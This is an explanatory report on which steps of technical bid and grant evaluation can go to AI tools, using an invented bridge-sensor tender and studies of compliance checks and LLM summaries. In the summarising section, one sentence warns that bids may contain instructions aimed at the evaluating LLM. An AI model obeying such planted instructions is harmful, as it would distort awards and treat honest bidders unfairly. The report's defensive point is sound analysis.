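# Which technical evaluation tasks can be delegated to AI and which require human judgement

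## What a technical evaluation is and which tasks make it up

A technical evaluation assesses the merits of competing proposals, apart from price, against criteria that the organiser has published in advance. Government agencies carry one out when they buy something too complex to choose on price alone. Research funders do the same with grant applications, and sponsors of innovation prizes do so with entries. Appointed evaluators read the proposals and give each one a grade or score on each criterion. Someone must then be able to explain to the unsuccessful competitors why they were not chosen.

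These tasks take a lot of reading. *AI in Government Source Selection*, from George Mason University's Baroni Center, describes evaluation teams with large numbers of proposals, too few evaluators and compressed schedules, and calls it unsurprising that agencies are looking to artificial intelligence (AI) for help. Some evaluators may already be using AI without permission. The National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) warns contractors that evaluators may be using it to summarise proposals and draft findings, often in competitions whose published terms do not mention AI.

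US federal procurement shows the work most clearly because its rules specify who does what. The relevant rules are in Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for buying. Part 15 currently has two versions. The codified version includes the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.3* (2026), on how agencies choose a winner. A shorter rewrite appears in the Department of Energy's *Part 15* (2026). Virtually all federal agencies have adopted the rewritten texts, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). At the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, told staff to follow the rewrite from 3 November 2025. In September 2026, the council that writes the regulation began the formal process of replacing the codified Part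 15. In late October 2026, there was still no federal acquisition rule on the use of AI in bid evaluation, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

### An invented example

In an invented tender that later sections return to, a federal agency wants a system of sensors that will warn engineers when a bridge starts to crack or shift. It receives twelve bids of 200 pages each. The company behind bid A promises to finish in 9 months but discloses on page 143 that it has not yet hired its lead engineer. The company behind bid B promises 14 months and has its team in place.

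An evaluator who reads every bid must read 2,400 pages, and the most important passage in bid A is only a line or two long.

### From receipt to award

First, the contracting officer, the official who runs the competition and signs the contract, records when each bid arrives. Under the rewritten rules, the deadline is 4:30 p.m. local time unless the agency has named another hour, and the officer normally disregards late bids. The officer can make exceptions, for instance when the late bid is the only one, but must also judge whether accepting it would unduly delay the purchase.

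The next task is the compliance check, which tests whether a proposal contains what the instructions require. In the standard federal format, Section L of the request for proposals holds the instructions and Section M holds the criteria. The check covers whether every bid has its technical volume, price volume and signed certificates in the format Section L prescribes, but not whether the bid is any good.

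The evaluators then read the bids against the criteria in Section M. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, they assess both the proposal and the company's ability to perform the contract. They may judge both only on the factors that the agency announced. If an evaluator admires a feature of bid B that no criterion covers, that feature must not affect the evaluation.

Evaluators record findings as they read. A finding is a strength, weakness or deficiency, tied to a passage of the proposal and to a criterion. For bid A, one might read, "The lead engineer has not yet been hired (page 143). This is a weakness under the staffing criterion because a late appointment would threaten the 9-month schedule." Both versions of Part 15 define a weakness as a flaw that increases the risk of unsuccessful performance, and a significant weakness as one that appreciably increases that risk. Neither defines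 a strength, although evaluators must record strengths too.

The two versions define a deficiency, the most serious kind of finding, differently. In the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.001 Definitions*, it is either a material failure to meet a requirement or a combination of significant weaknesses that raises the risk to an unacceptable level. The rewrite drops the combination and defines a deficiency as any part of an offer that does not conform to a material requirement, meaning one that affects price, quantity, quality or delivery, or one that bidders had to meet when they submitted. The change could matter for bid A. Under the old wording, evaluators could add the vacancy to other serious flaws and conclude that the whole was too risky, but under the new wording they would look for a requirement that the bid fails, such as an instruction to name a lead engineer already under contract.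 The National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026) predicts that the proposed definition will give contracting officers more room to negotiate over weaknesses that break no material requirement. The new definition also makes finding a deficiency more like comparing two texts, the sort of task people are most ready to give to a machine, although it still takes more than comparison because a requirement can be material through its effect on quality.

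The evaluators then use their findings to rate the proposals. A rating is the grade or score a proposal receives on a criterion. On staffing, an evaluator might rate bid A "marginal", citing page 143, and bid B "good", citing the team already in place. Agencies may use colours, adjectives, numbers or rank orders, and under the codified text they need not tell bidders in advance which method they use.

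Evaluators commonly work alone first and confer afterwards. Under the Unified Facilities Criteria's *UFC 4-214-02*, a US defence construction manual, every team member reviews every proposal and documents its strengths, weaknesses, deficiencies and uncertainties, which the team then discusses at a consensus meeting. An evaluator who missed a page can learn of it from a colleague who read it, provided that the two did not start from the same summary. On large purchases, evaluators divide up more of the reading. In the U.S. Army's *Source Selection Team Roles & Responsibilities*, groups of evaluators each take particular areas of the proposal, and the chair ensures that they apply the criteria uniformly and tries to build agreement among them.

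The agency may award the contract at this point if it reserved the right to do so. Otherwise the contracting officer selects a group of bidders, called the "competitive range", for negotiation and discusses with each bidder at least the deficiencies and significant weaknesses in its proposal. The bidders can then revise their proposals. If the company behind bid A has hired an engineer in the meantime, the evaluators have to read the revised page 143 and may change their rating.

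The officials then compare the proposals side by side and assess how much the differences matter. The last task is the trade-off decision, in which the source selection authority chooses a winner by weighing differences in merit against differences in price. If bid B costs more than bid A, for example, the agency must decide whether a team already at work is worth the extra money. The source selection authority is the contracting officer unless the head of the agency appoints someone else, and the decision must represent that person's independent judgement. The authority must give the reasons in writing, including the benefits that justify any additional cost, but need not put a number on the trade-off.

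The bridge tender is a trade-off competition, but some competitions have no trade-off, which affects how much judgement there is to delegate. An agency can announce that it will take the cheapest bid that meets the minimum requirements. The evaluators then decide only whether each bid is acceptable. Outside the Defense Department, agencies may use this method only where, among other conditions, they expect the choice between proposals to need little or no subjective judgement. Under the Department of Energy text, they are also to avoid it as far as practicable for information technology, cybersecurity and other knowledge-based services. An agency can instead announce that it will take the best technical proposal if its price is fair and reasonable. The evaluators' ratings then almost entirely determine which bid wins.

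The officials build a written record throughout the evaluation. According to the Unified Facilities Criteria, the file should contain the basis for the award, the results for each bidder and a comparative analysis of the proposals. A losing bidder can ask for a debriefing, at which the agency must disclose, among other things, the significant weaknesses and deficiencies it found in that company's bid and a summary of why it chose the winner. The evaluators must support the debriefing and may have to answer questions about a page they read months earlier. If the answers do not satisfy the company, it can file a bid protest, a formal challenge to the award.

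### Who does what, in procurement and elsewhere

In the US, according to a Defense Intelligence Agency guide, the evaluation board evaluates proposals, the advisory council compares them and the source selection authority selects the winner. Under the guide, the council is optional, and the board compares the proposals if there is no council. The US Army requires all three bodies for purchases of $100 million or more, except where the cheapest acceptable bid wins. It does not let the source selection authority delegate the decision.

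Grant review and innovation prizes have no single rulebook, and practice varies from one funder to the next. The usual counterparts look like this:

| Step | US source selection | Grant review | Innovation prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt and compliance check | Contracting officer and staff | Funder's programme staff | Organiser's staff |
| Reading, findings, individual ratings | Evaluation board | Outside specialists in the field | Judges, often after a first screening |
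| Consensus | Evaluation board, led by its chair | Review panel | Jury |
| Comparison | Advisory council, or the board | Review panel, usually by ranking | Jury |
| Final choice | Source selection authority | Funding committee or director | Jury or sponsor |
| Written record | Contract file and debriefing | Reviews and panel summary | Jury's reasons, often brief |

The largest difference is in the final choice. A procurement official usually picks one winner and takes price into account. A research funder normally goes down a ranked list until the money runs out, so a small error near the cut-off can change who gets a grant, while the same error at the top has no effect. Prize organisers may have far more entries than judges can read closely, so their most pressing decision is often which entries to drop first.

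### Three kinds of tool

"AI" in this field covers programs that have little in common, and the Baroni Center separates three kinds.

The simplest evaluation software follows fixed rules that a programmer writes out in full, such as flagging any bid that is over 200 pages or any bid that lacks a signed certificate. Anyone who doubts the result can read the rule and repeat the check by hand.

A trained classifier sorts material into categories learned from examples. Given enough paragraphs that people have labelled "staffing", "schedule" or "maintenance", it can send page 143 of bid A to the evaluators who deal with staffing. The agency can test how often the classifier sorts correctly, but will usually find it harder to explain why it put a particular paragraph where it did.

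The third kind is the large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and writes text. It composes an answer piece by piece from the request and the documents supplied. An evaluator can ask the same LLM to list the attachments to bid A, summarise the bid's schedule, draft an account of its weaknesses or say whether it should win. The LLM will answer each request in fluent prose, and the software does not indicate which requests go beyond clerical help.

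The researchers at George Mason argue that the need for explanation and oversight grows as a system moves from procedural support towards subjective analysis. That is sensible, but the kind of tool does not determine the kind of work. A spreadsheet that multiplies scores by weights and ranks the twelve bids applies a fixed, transparent rule, yet it produces an overall judgement. An LLM that only reports whether a certificate is attached performs a clerical task.

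### Three kinds of work, and how one becomes another

The tasks fall into three kinds, according to what someone wants to know. Administrative tasks, which include receipt and most compliance checks, establish whether something is there. Analytical tasks, such as extracting and tabulating the twelve schedules, establish what a bid says and how the bids differ. Evaluative tasks, which include ratings and the trade-off, involve judging how good a proposal is and whether the company will succeed. Most of the matters the Baroni Center lists as "not purely mechanical" are evaluative: risk, feasibility, the credibility of a management approach, the merit of an innovation, and the relevance of past performance.

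A finding can combine analysis and evaluation. In the note on page 143, the analysis is that the company has not hired its lead engineer, and the evaluation is that this is a weakness because it endangers the schedule. An AI could get the analysis right and the evaluation wrong. It could also report that the engineer has not been hired without connecting this to the promised 9-month schedule.

The same line of text can require all three kinds of work. A fixed rule can confirm that bid A contains a staffing plan. Someone has to read the page to find that the plan does not name a lead engineer who works for the company. Whether the vacancy makes 9 months implausible depends on how quickly the company can recruit, how much of the work can start without the engineer, and how such projects tend to go. A form that asks only "staffing plan adequate: yes/no" combines the three questions, so whoever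 or whatever ticks the box also answers the last one.

Summarising can also shift from paperwork into evaluation, though less visibly. The George Mason researchers list document summarisation among the lower-risk functions with which an agency might begin. But their article also describes a hypothetical case in which an agency uses AI to summarise twenty long cybersecurity proposals. The evaluators still read the proposals and decide the ratings, yet a losing company protests that the summaries left out what set its bid apart. Shortening 200 pages to two requires deciding what matters, including whether page 143 of bid A does. It is therefore safer to treat a summary as analytical work that involves an evaluative choice than as paperwork.

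### What it means to keep the rating

According to the Baroni Center, the most defensible approach is probably for AI to support the administrative and analytical tasks while officials independently assess its conclusions and stay accountable for every judgement and rating. Without that independent assessment, officials may be unable to explain the ratings they sign. Suppose an evaluator reads a two-page AI summary of bid A that omits the vacancy, accepts the suggested rating of "good" and signs. The rating is formally hers, but at the debriefing she cannot explain why page 143 did not trouble her, because she never saw it.

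The commentary in PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* argues on legal grounds that LLM outputs probably cannot replace an agency's documented and independent judgement. A later section covers what the law requires of evaluators. The first, practical question is what an evaluator must have read herself, and when she may see the AI's assessment, for the rating to be her own judgement.

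## Checking whether a proposal is complete and compliant

An evaluator can rely on a tool's compliance check without reading the whole bid herself, because the answers are easy to verify. If the tool reports that a bid has no signed certificate, she can open the attachments and look. Compliance answers are usually either right or wrong, so an agency can count a tool's mistakes before depending on it. Ratings can't be checked this way. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, note that there is no gold standard to mark experts' scores for grant proposals against.

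### The four steps

First, someone turns the instructions into a list of requirements, each narrow enough for a yes-or-no answer. If Section L of the bridge tender asks for a technical volume of no more than 200 pages, with a staffing plan that names the lead engineer, the list needs four entries: the volume, the page limit, the plan and the name. Someone also has to update the list when the requirements change. Orjan (2026), in *Formalising Bidder-Experience Verification in Public Procurement*, warns that a later correction can replace a published requirement, so software can extract a sentence accurately and still apply the wrong rule. If the agency had raised the page limit from 150 to 200 and the list still had 150, the tool would flag all twelve bids.

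The tool then looks for the passage or attachment that answers each requirement. In *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks*, Haufe and Stolzenburg (2026) describe a typical method, which they tested on a German university's purchasing documents. The software cuts each document into overlapping excerpts, ranks them by shared words and then by similarity of meaning, and gives the LLM only the top six for each question. In a 200-page bid, a search like this might miss the relevant page. The LLM would then answer without having seen it, and could report "not found" even though the bid contains the answer.

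Next, the tool decides whether the bid meets the requirement. The tool needs more options than yes or no, because some passages are unclear and some evidence is missing. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a test in which an LLM checked 11 loan applications against 36 rules, for 396 checks in total. The LLM marked 290 as compliant, 41 as policy exceptions, 38 as non-compliant, 25 as missing information and 2 as needing manual review.

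Finally, the tool reports the exceptions to a person, ideally with the page it relied on. In the loan test, that person would have had about ten items to review per application. Some "non-compliant" results were accurate only for the files the LLM had received, because the researchers had not supplied every document the rule required. The same could happen in a tender if a company uploaded its certificate to a different part of the website.

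The LLM also missed two things in the loan test. One was the absence of covenants, the borrower's binding promises. LLMs are generally better at noticing what a document contains than what it lacks. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original text and a copy with lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. Three models found almost every line inserted into a poem but did far worse at identifying deleted lines.

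Those models were from early 2025, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in LLMs that check doctors' notes against consultation transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin flip, the LLMs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling flawed notes from intact ones when the researchers had added or altered a fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when they had removed one. Rewording the question did not solve the problem. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged about 6% of sound notes.

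An agency is better placed because it has published its requirements and does not have to reconstruct them from a conversation. It should still ask an LLM about specific requirements, such as "Does the staffing plan name a lead engineer, and on which page?", rather than whether anything is missing from bid A. A specific question tells the LLM what to look for, and the page number lets the evaluator check the answer.

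### When a fixed rule is enough

A fixed rule works well for checks that do not depend on the bid's wording, such as page limits and missing signatures. It is less reliable for a requirement such as "explain how you will maintain the sensors", because a company might answer under the heading "Keeping the system running", where a search for "maintain" would find nothing.

An LLM can often recognise that two different wordings mean the same thing. In *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), a study at the German central bank, researchers valued an LLM's ability to treat "in full" and "100% of the amount" as equivalent, and to match an English term with its German counterpart. They could also adapt the system without retraining, by adding a description or an example to its instructions. But they concluded that simple methods without an LLM may be enough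 for many tasks.

Haufe and Stolzenburg's results support that caution. They compared several ways of telling valid offers from invoices, delivery notes and other paperwork in 200 real documents, 70 of which were valid offers. The fixed rules searched for words such as "quotation" and patterns such as dates. The counts below are approximate, calculated from the reported averages.

| Method | Valid offers turned away (of 70) | Other documents let through (of 130) |
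|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | 8 | 20 |
| Smaller LLM | 13 | 7 |
| Larger LLM | 5 | 12 |
| Learned word patterns with written rules, no LLM | 4 | 11 |

The larger LLM beat the fixed patterns on both measures, but the smaller one rejected more valid offers than the patterns did, and a system with no LLM did slightly better than either LLM. The documents averaged about two pages, and one of the two researchers decided which offers were valid. The university's privacy rules also limited the test to LLMs that could run on its own computers. The result shows that an agency should try the simpler method before paying for an LLM, but it doesn't show how today's strongest models would handle a 200-page bid.

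### Counting the mistakes

A compliance tool can raise a false alarm by flagging a requirement that the bid meets, or miss a defect by passing a requirement that the bid fails. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real defects that the tool flags.

In the bridge tender, 12 bids with 50 requirements each give 600 checks. Suppose that 30 of them involve real defects and that the tool gets 2% of the checks wrong, which is 12 mistakes. The effect depends on which mistakes they are:

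| | All 12 mistakes are false alarms | All 12 mistakes are misses |
|---|---|---|
| Real defects flagged | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Total flags | 42 | 18 |
| Precision | 71% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 60% |

Two tools can both be 98% accurate even if one finds every defect and the other misses two in five. An agency that asks a supplier only for an accuracy figure cannot tell them apart. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well an LLM found faults in written requirements. The LLM's median accuracy was 74%, but it found a median of only 33% of the faults. Most of the requirements were sound, so it could score well by not flagging them.

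Precision also falls when defects are rare. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (2025) describes a tool that checked 10,841 patent sentences, 5% of which broke a rule. The tool caught every one and wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of the compliant sentences, but there were so many compliant sentences that about 9% of its flags were wrong. If it had wrongly flagged 2% of them, more than a quarter of its flags would have been wrong.

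The harm from a false alarm depends on what the agency does with the flag. A contracting officer who opens each of the 42 flagged passages would waste perhaps an hour on the 12 false alarms. But if the agency lets the tool reject any flagged bid, those 12 mistakes could remove most of the competition. They would affect about eight of the twelve bids if they were scattered at random. They might also cluster, since a tool that misreads one requirement is likely to misread it in every bid.

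Wrongly rejecting a bid usually does more harm than wrongly passing one, because nobody reads a rejected bid again. The agency may lose its best offer and learn of the mistake only if the company protests. A wrongly passed bid goes on to the evaluators, who may notice the defect. If they miss it too, the agency may award the contract to a company whose bid does not comply, but it can correct the mistake at any point before the award. It is therefore reasonable to set the AI tool to flag even doubtful defects and to let only a person reject a bid. A later section covers rejecting bids for low quality.

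Misses are harder to count than false alarms because a reviewer who checks only the flagged items never sees them. To find misses, someone has to check a sample of the items the tool passed.

### The Portuguese deployments

The most detailed figures from live public programmes come from Portugal. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. One checked households' claims to the Environmental Fund for energy-saving work such as new windows and solar panels. The other helped reviewers with companies' applications for money to expand abroad, which went to COMPETE, part of the Portugal 2030 funding programme.

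The household scheme received about 80,000 applications with an average of eleven documents each, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items for every application. The LLM extracted details such as names, amounts and dates from the invoices and certificates, and the software compared these with the applicant's entries on the form. It marked items "No Verification Needed" if the details matched and "Manual Check" if they differed. About one document in ten was in a format that the system could not read, and the software flagged those for reviewers to check themselves.

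Reviewers became 20.1% more productive, and the whole evaluation took over two months less. In a test on about 7,000 fields from 200 applications, 88% of the outputs were accurate, and reviewers could skip manual validation of about 76% of the fields. The 76% includes wrong answers that a reviewer could recognise at a glance, such as a misplaced digit. Productivity rose by much less than 76% because reviewers still had to investigate the mismatches and complete the other parts of the evaluation.

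The researchers use "false positive" for a case in which the system overlooks a real error, which this report calls a miss. They describe the rate as "negligible", but even rare misses would add up across the scheme. The test covered about 35 fields per application, which would make 2.8 million fields in total. One miss per thousand fields would leave 2,800 errors undetected, in fields that reviewers had been told they need not verify. A test on 200 applications also provides little evidence about the kinds of error that occur only occasionally.

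The developers prioritized avoiding false alarms, which add to reviewers' work. That makes sense for 80,000 similar claims, but an agency with twelve bids has time to investigate more flags per bid. In Portugal, false alarms also led some reviewers to lose confidence in the system, though the errors were mostly minor.

After the system arrived, the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, and requests for clarification fell slightly, from 2.13 to 2.05 per application. Marques and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as reviewers gaining experience. Appeals would also fall if the system led reviewers to approve more claims, whether or not the claims were valid.

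The COMPETE system mainly drafted summaries and preliminary scores, but its LLM also had to decide which of a company's proposed activities qualified for funding, a task close to compliance checking. On 764 past applications that eight reviewers had assessed without AI, its agreement with individual reviewers ranged from 58% to 85%. The 58% came from a reviewer who assessed only 17 applications and may simply have been stricter, accepting 64% of the activities while the other seven each accepted at least 93%.

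When the LLM labelled activities as marketing or organisational, it agreed with the companies' own labels about 90% of the time and with the reviewers' labels about 70% of the time. This is worrying because an LLM that tends to accept applicants' descriptions of their own projects is a weak check on those descriptions.

Other public bodies have reported much less about errors. According to Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* (2026), the Finnish government's shared service centre has a bot that checks the format and completeness of invoices and reports what percentage are valid. ECM Connection (2026) describes a Latvian prototype that checks the buyer's tender documents, not the bids, against procurement law. In The Nation, a Thai newspaper, a World Bank speaker claimed that AI can cut the time needed to finish evaluation reports from months to under 30 minutes, but that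 doesn't show the reports are correct. UCSF's *Using Large Language Models for Educational Grant Review* does compare an AI's early check with people's. They agreed on 23 of 27 proposals, but with so few proposals, the true rate of agreement could be considerably higher or lower.

### Where checking becomes judgement

Some requirements look like checklist items but call for judgement. Suppose the bridge agency asks for three years' experience of monitoring bridges "or equivalent", and the company behind bid B offers three years of monitoring tunnels. An LLM can find the passage and confirm the dates, but whether the experience is equivalent depends on how similar the engineering problems are. The consultancy Technopolis Group calls this middle ground "interpretative compliance" and includes in it whether costs are reasonable.

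Clear rules can reduce the judgement needed. Under the Romanian rules that Orjan sets out, a buyer counts only the relevant activities in a mixed contract. If a company held a €2 million road contract that included €300,000 of sensor work, only the €300,000 would count towards a requirement for sensor experience. A subcontractor gets credit only for its own share of a job. Once someone has decided which activities are relevant, software can do the rest of the calculation, but companies' disputes are often about that decision.

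Orjan also separates having experience from proving it, since a company may have done the work but lack the client's acceptance certificate. The proposed system can therefore return "conditional" or "unresolved" as well as "pass" or "fail". Orjan tested its rules on one anonymised case, using data that someone had already structured. The test shows that the rules can be written down, but not that an AI can reliably extract the facts from old contracts.

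A missing document is also not always a material defect. Suppose a tool correctly reports that bid A lacks a table of contents and the name of a lead engineer. Under the rewritten US rules, the requirement for a table of contents is probably not material. The requirement to name a lead engineer may be, either because Section L required a name at submission or because the vacancy threatens delivery. An official has to decide whether it is material, and should record the reason separately from the tool's report.

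The tool can wrongly mark a requirement as met when a bid discloses that it falls short. In the second miss in the loan test, the LLM detected that an application departed from the lender's policy but marked the rule as compliant because the application had disclosed the departure. Bid A similarly discloses on page 143 that the company has no lead engineer, but this does not satisfy a requirement to name one.

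Even when a defect is material, the company may be able to correct it. Romanian law lets a buyer ask for missing documents or clarification, as long as it treats bidders equally and gives none an evident competitive advantage. By that standard, a certificate the company held before the deadline and forgot to attach seems easier to accept than an engineer it hired afterwards. In US source selection, the company can correct an omission if the agency negotiates with it, but may lose the competition because of that omission if the agency awards the contract without negotiating.

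If the tool misses an omission, the agency can treat bidders unfairly without anyone noticing. For example, the tool may find that bid A lacks a certificate but overlook the same gap in bid B. The agency may then penalise only company A, or invite only company A to correct its bid. Before acting on any omission, the contracting officer should look up that requirement in all twelve bids, which takes minutes once the list exists.

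## Summarising proposals and drafting strengths and weaknesses

A compliance tool works from the agency's published list of requirements. An LLM that summarises a bid has no such list and must select from 200 pages what an evaluator needs to know. Most available measurements of AI summaries come from medicine, where doctors have compared the summaries with the underlying records. A patient's file resembles a bid in that a single line can change the decision.

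### From 200 pages to a draft finding

Software first converts the bid into plain text, which can remove charts. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that timelines in grant proposals were often images, which were rebuilt as tables for the LLM. If the software skips a bar chart showing company A's schedule, every later step works from a bid without a schedule.

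The LLM then sorts the text by criterion, a task the Baroni Center lists among the likely uses of AI in source selection. This is risky because one passage may belong under several criteria. The line on page 143 matters to both staffing and the schedule. If the LLM files it only under staffing, the evaluator who rates schedules will see a promise of 9 months and nothing that casts doubt on it. On a large purchase, where evaluators divide up the reading, she may have no other reason to open page 143.

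Next, the LLM summarises the sorted passages. It can leave out something in the bid or add something that is not there. These two errors need different checks.

To compare bids, the agency can have the LLM answer the same questions about every bid and put the answers in a table. It can also give the LLM two bids at a time and ask which is better. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) describes the second method, applied to proposals for experiments at a physics facility. For every pair of proposals in a round, the LLM summarised each one, compared them, gave its reasoning and picked a winner. With twelve bids there are 66 pairs, and the LLM would summarise bid A eleven times. It might mention the vacancy in some summaries and omit it from others. The method also picks a winner, which an evaluator does not need if she only wants to know how the bids differ.

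A table is easier to check, but using one can still lead to uneven treatment of bidders. A blank in the row for "lead engineer" could mean that the company named nobody or that the LLM missed the page. As with missing documents, the evaluator should follow up blanks in the same way for every bid. In the Baroni Center's hypothetical protest, a company questions whether the AI interpreted all the bids consistently, and the evaluators struggle to explain why the AI prioritised some elements.

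Finally, the LLM drafts findings, such as lists of strengths and weaknesses under each criterion. These drafts may look much like an evaluator's own. One danger is that the LLM applies a criterion the tender never stated. Because many proposals include a plan to reduce carbon emissions, it might record company B's lack of one as a weakness. If Section M does not mention emissions, an evaluator who copies the finding breaks the rule against using unannounced factors.

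Draft strengths can also be too generic. "The company offers a robust and well-structured approach" could describe every bid in a competition. An evaluator can test a draft strength by replacing the company's name with another bidder's. If the sentence is still true, it gives her no reason to rate the two companies differently, and she can't use it to explain the rating to either of them.

The LLM can also invent a strength or weakness. A later section covers a protest in which a company, TRAX, alleges this kind of error. Bids may also contain instructions aimed at the LLM, so the agency should treat every bid as untrusted input.

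### Omission and invention

Omission seems to be more common than invention in AI-written medical notes. Fox and colleagues cite three published audits, in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on 147 AI summaries of patients' charts. Most of their feedback was positive, but the inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented information. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, which tested software that writes up consultations, also found that omissions were more common than inventions. The software most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and the symptoms patients had reported.

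LLMs still invent details often enough to matter, and some of what they invent is what a document of that type usually contains. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers counted 15 cases in which the LLM had filled in a redacted passage with content such as "headache", and another 11 in which it had added follow-up appointments that were not in the original note. Fox and colleagues describe two commercial products that recorded a physical examination after a telephone call. An LLM summarising bid A could similarly invent a lead engineer, because most bids for bridge sensors have one.

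The LLM can also change a single word. In one of the 147 chart summaries, it described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate". The equivalent error in bid A would be changing "expects to appoint" to "has appointed".

How much an LLM leaves out depends partly on how the important material is spread through the document. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on Canadian legal opinions and scientific articles. It broke each document's main arguments into separate facts and checked which appeared in the summary. In the legal opinions, the arguments made up only about 8% of the text, and the best models covered roughly 70% of the facts, compared with 98% for summaries written by people. In the scientific articles, the arguments made up about three-quarters of the text, and the best model covered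 about 80% of the facts, with people doing only slightly better.

The comparison favours people, because Elaraby and Litman treat the human summary as the upper bound and used small models from 2024. But the difference between the two kinds of document is still instructive, because the vacancy in bid A is one or two lines in 200 pages. Its position may also make an LLM more likely to miss it. Earlier research found that LLMs favour the beginning and end of a long document, and Elaraby and Litman found that position affected what their models covered.

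Stronger models write better summaries but have not closed the gap with humans. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on five collections of texts, one of them made up of very long documents. Readers who did not know the source of each summary ranked the human one above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence.

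These differences are modest, and the people who wrote the human summaries were not evaluators with many bids to read. Even so, it should concern an agency that the AI summaries scored higher for readability but lower for completeness. An evaluator can tell from the summary alone whether it reads well, but she has to check the bid to find out whether it is complete. If she assumes that a readable summary is also complete, she will trust the AI's summaries too much.

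Liu and colleagues also found that the models followed the order of the source more closely than people did, and condensed it less. This could give a company some control over the summary of its bid. Company A will put its 9-month promise on the first page and its vacancy much later, and an LLM that keeps this order may also keep the company's emphasis.

### How one missing line changes a rating

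Suppose the LLM produces this summary of company A's staffing plan: "The company proposes an experienced structural monitoring team. A lead engineer will oversee design, installation and testing, and will report monthly to the agency." The bid supports every word, but the summary omits that the company has not yet hired the lead engineer.

An evaluator who relies on this summary rates company A "good" on staffing instead of "marginal". She finds no reason to doubt its 9-month schedule and rates it above company B's 14-month schedule. When the officials compare the bids, company A appears to match company B on staffing and to be five months faster. If it is also cheaper, the source selection authority has no tradeoff to make. People assigned every rating and made the final decision, and each step followed reasonably from what they read.

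In an ordinary evaluation, a colleague might catch the mistake at the consensus meeting. Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of overlooking the vacancy when reading bid A. If three evaluators read it independently, the chance that all three overlook the vacancy is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If all three instead rely on one AI summary that has a 30% chance of omitting the vacancy, the chance that nobody at the meeting knows about it is 30%.

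The AI in this example is as careful as each evaluator, but the agency is worse off because it has replaced three readings with one. An accuracy test on single summaries would not reveal this problem, since it would show the AI performing as well as a person.

### What a page reference can verify

The obvious safeguard is to make the LLM cite a page and sentence for each statement. This works well against invented details. If the summary names a lead engineer and cites page 31, the evaluator can look for the name there. She would also catch the error if the summary said "has appointed" where the company wrote "expects to appoint".

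A reference cannot show that the summary is complete. The statement that a lead engineer will oversee installation could have a correct reference to page 31, and the evaluator could check it and every other statement without reading page 143. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains that omissions are hard to check because missing information leaves no text in the summary to inspect.

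References also don't help the evaluator check many weaknesses. For "The company does not explain how it will replace faulty sensors", the LLM has no page to cite because the explanation is supposedly missing. The evaluator has to search the bid herself. If she accepts the draft because the other findings had good references, she may penalise a company for omitting something that is on page 160.

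Using a second LLM to look for omissions runs into the weakness described in the previous section. When Fox and colleagues asked LLMs whether medical notes were complete as well as accurate, the versions that answered yes or no flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions. They also flagged 32% of the notes that had none. (Fox works for a company that runs checks of this kind.)

Karkehabadi and colleagues instead changed one fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measured how much this lowered the probability an LLM assigned to the existing summary. The probability should fall noticeably if the summary contains the fact and change little if it doesn't. They tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a given fact and one without.

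With several changes per fact, the method had a 76% to 83% chance of ranking a summary with an omission as more suspect than one without, depending on the LLM. The best of the other methods the researchers tried had a 64% chance. But part of the effect came from the wording. When the researchers adjusted a simpler version of the method for changes that left the meaning intact, its chance fell to between 59% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The user also has to specify which fact to test, so an evaluator would already need to know about the vacancy to check whether the summary omitted it.

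*OmitEHR* (2026) distinguishes whether a sentence in the source belongs in the summary from whether the summary includes its content. Software can partly check whether the content is included by comparing the texts. To judge what belongs, the system learns from past summaries written by clinicians. A hospital has thousands of these, but an agency buying bridge sensors may have no comparable evaluations for a system to learn from.

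An LLM's unguided rating of importance is a poor substitute for written criteria. When Fox and colleagues had two LLMs rate the importance of medical details, agreement was only 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written guide to what made a detail serious, a different pair of LLMs scored 0.66 on a larger set of details. An agency that tells the LLM what counts as a serious staffing problem should therefore get more consistent results than one that asks for "key points".

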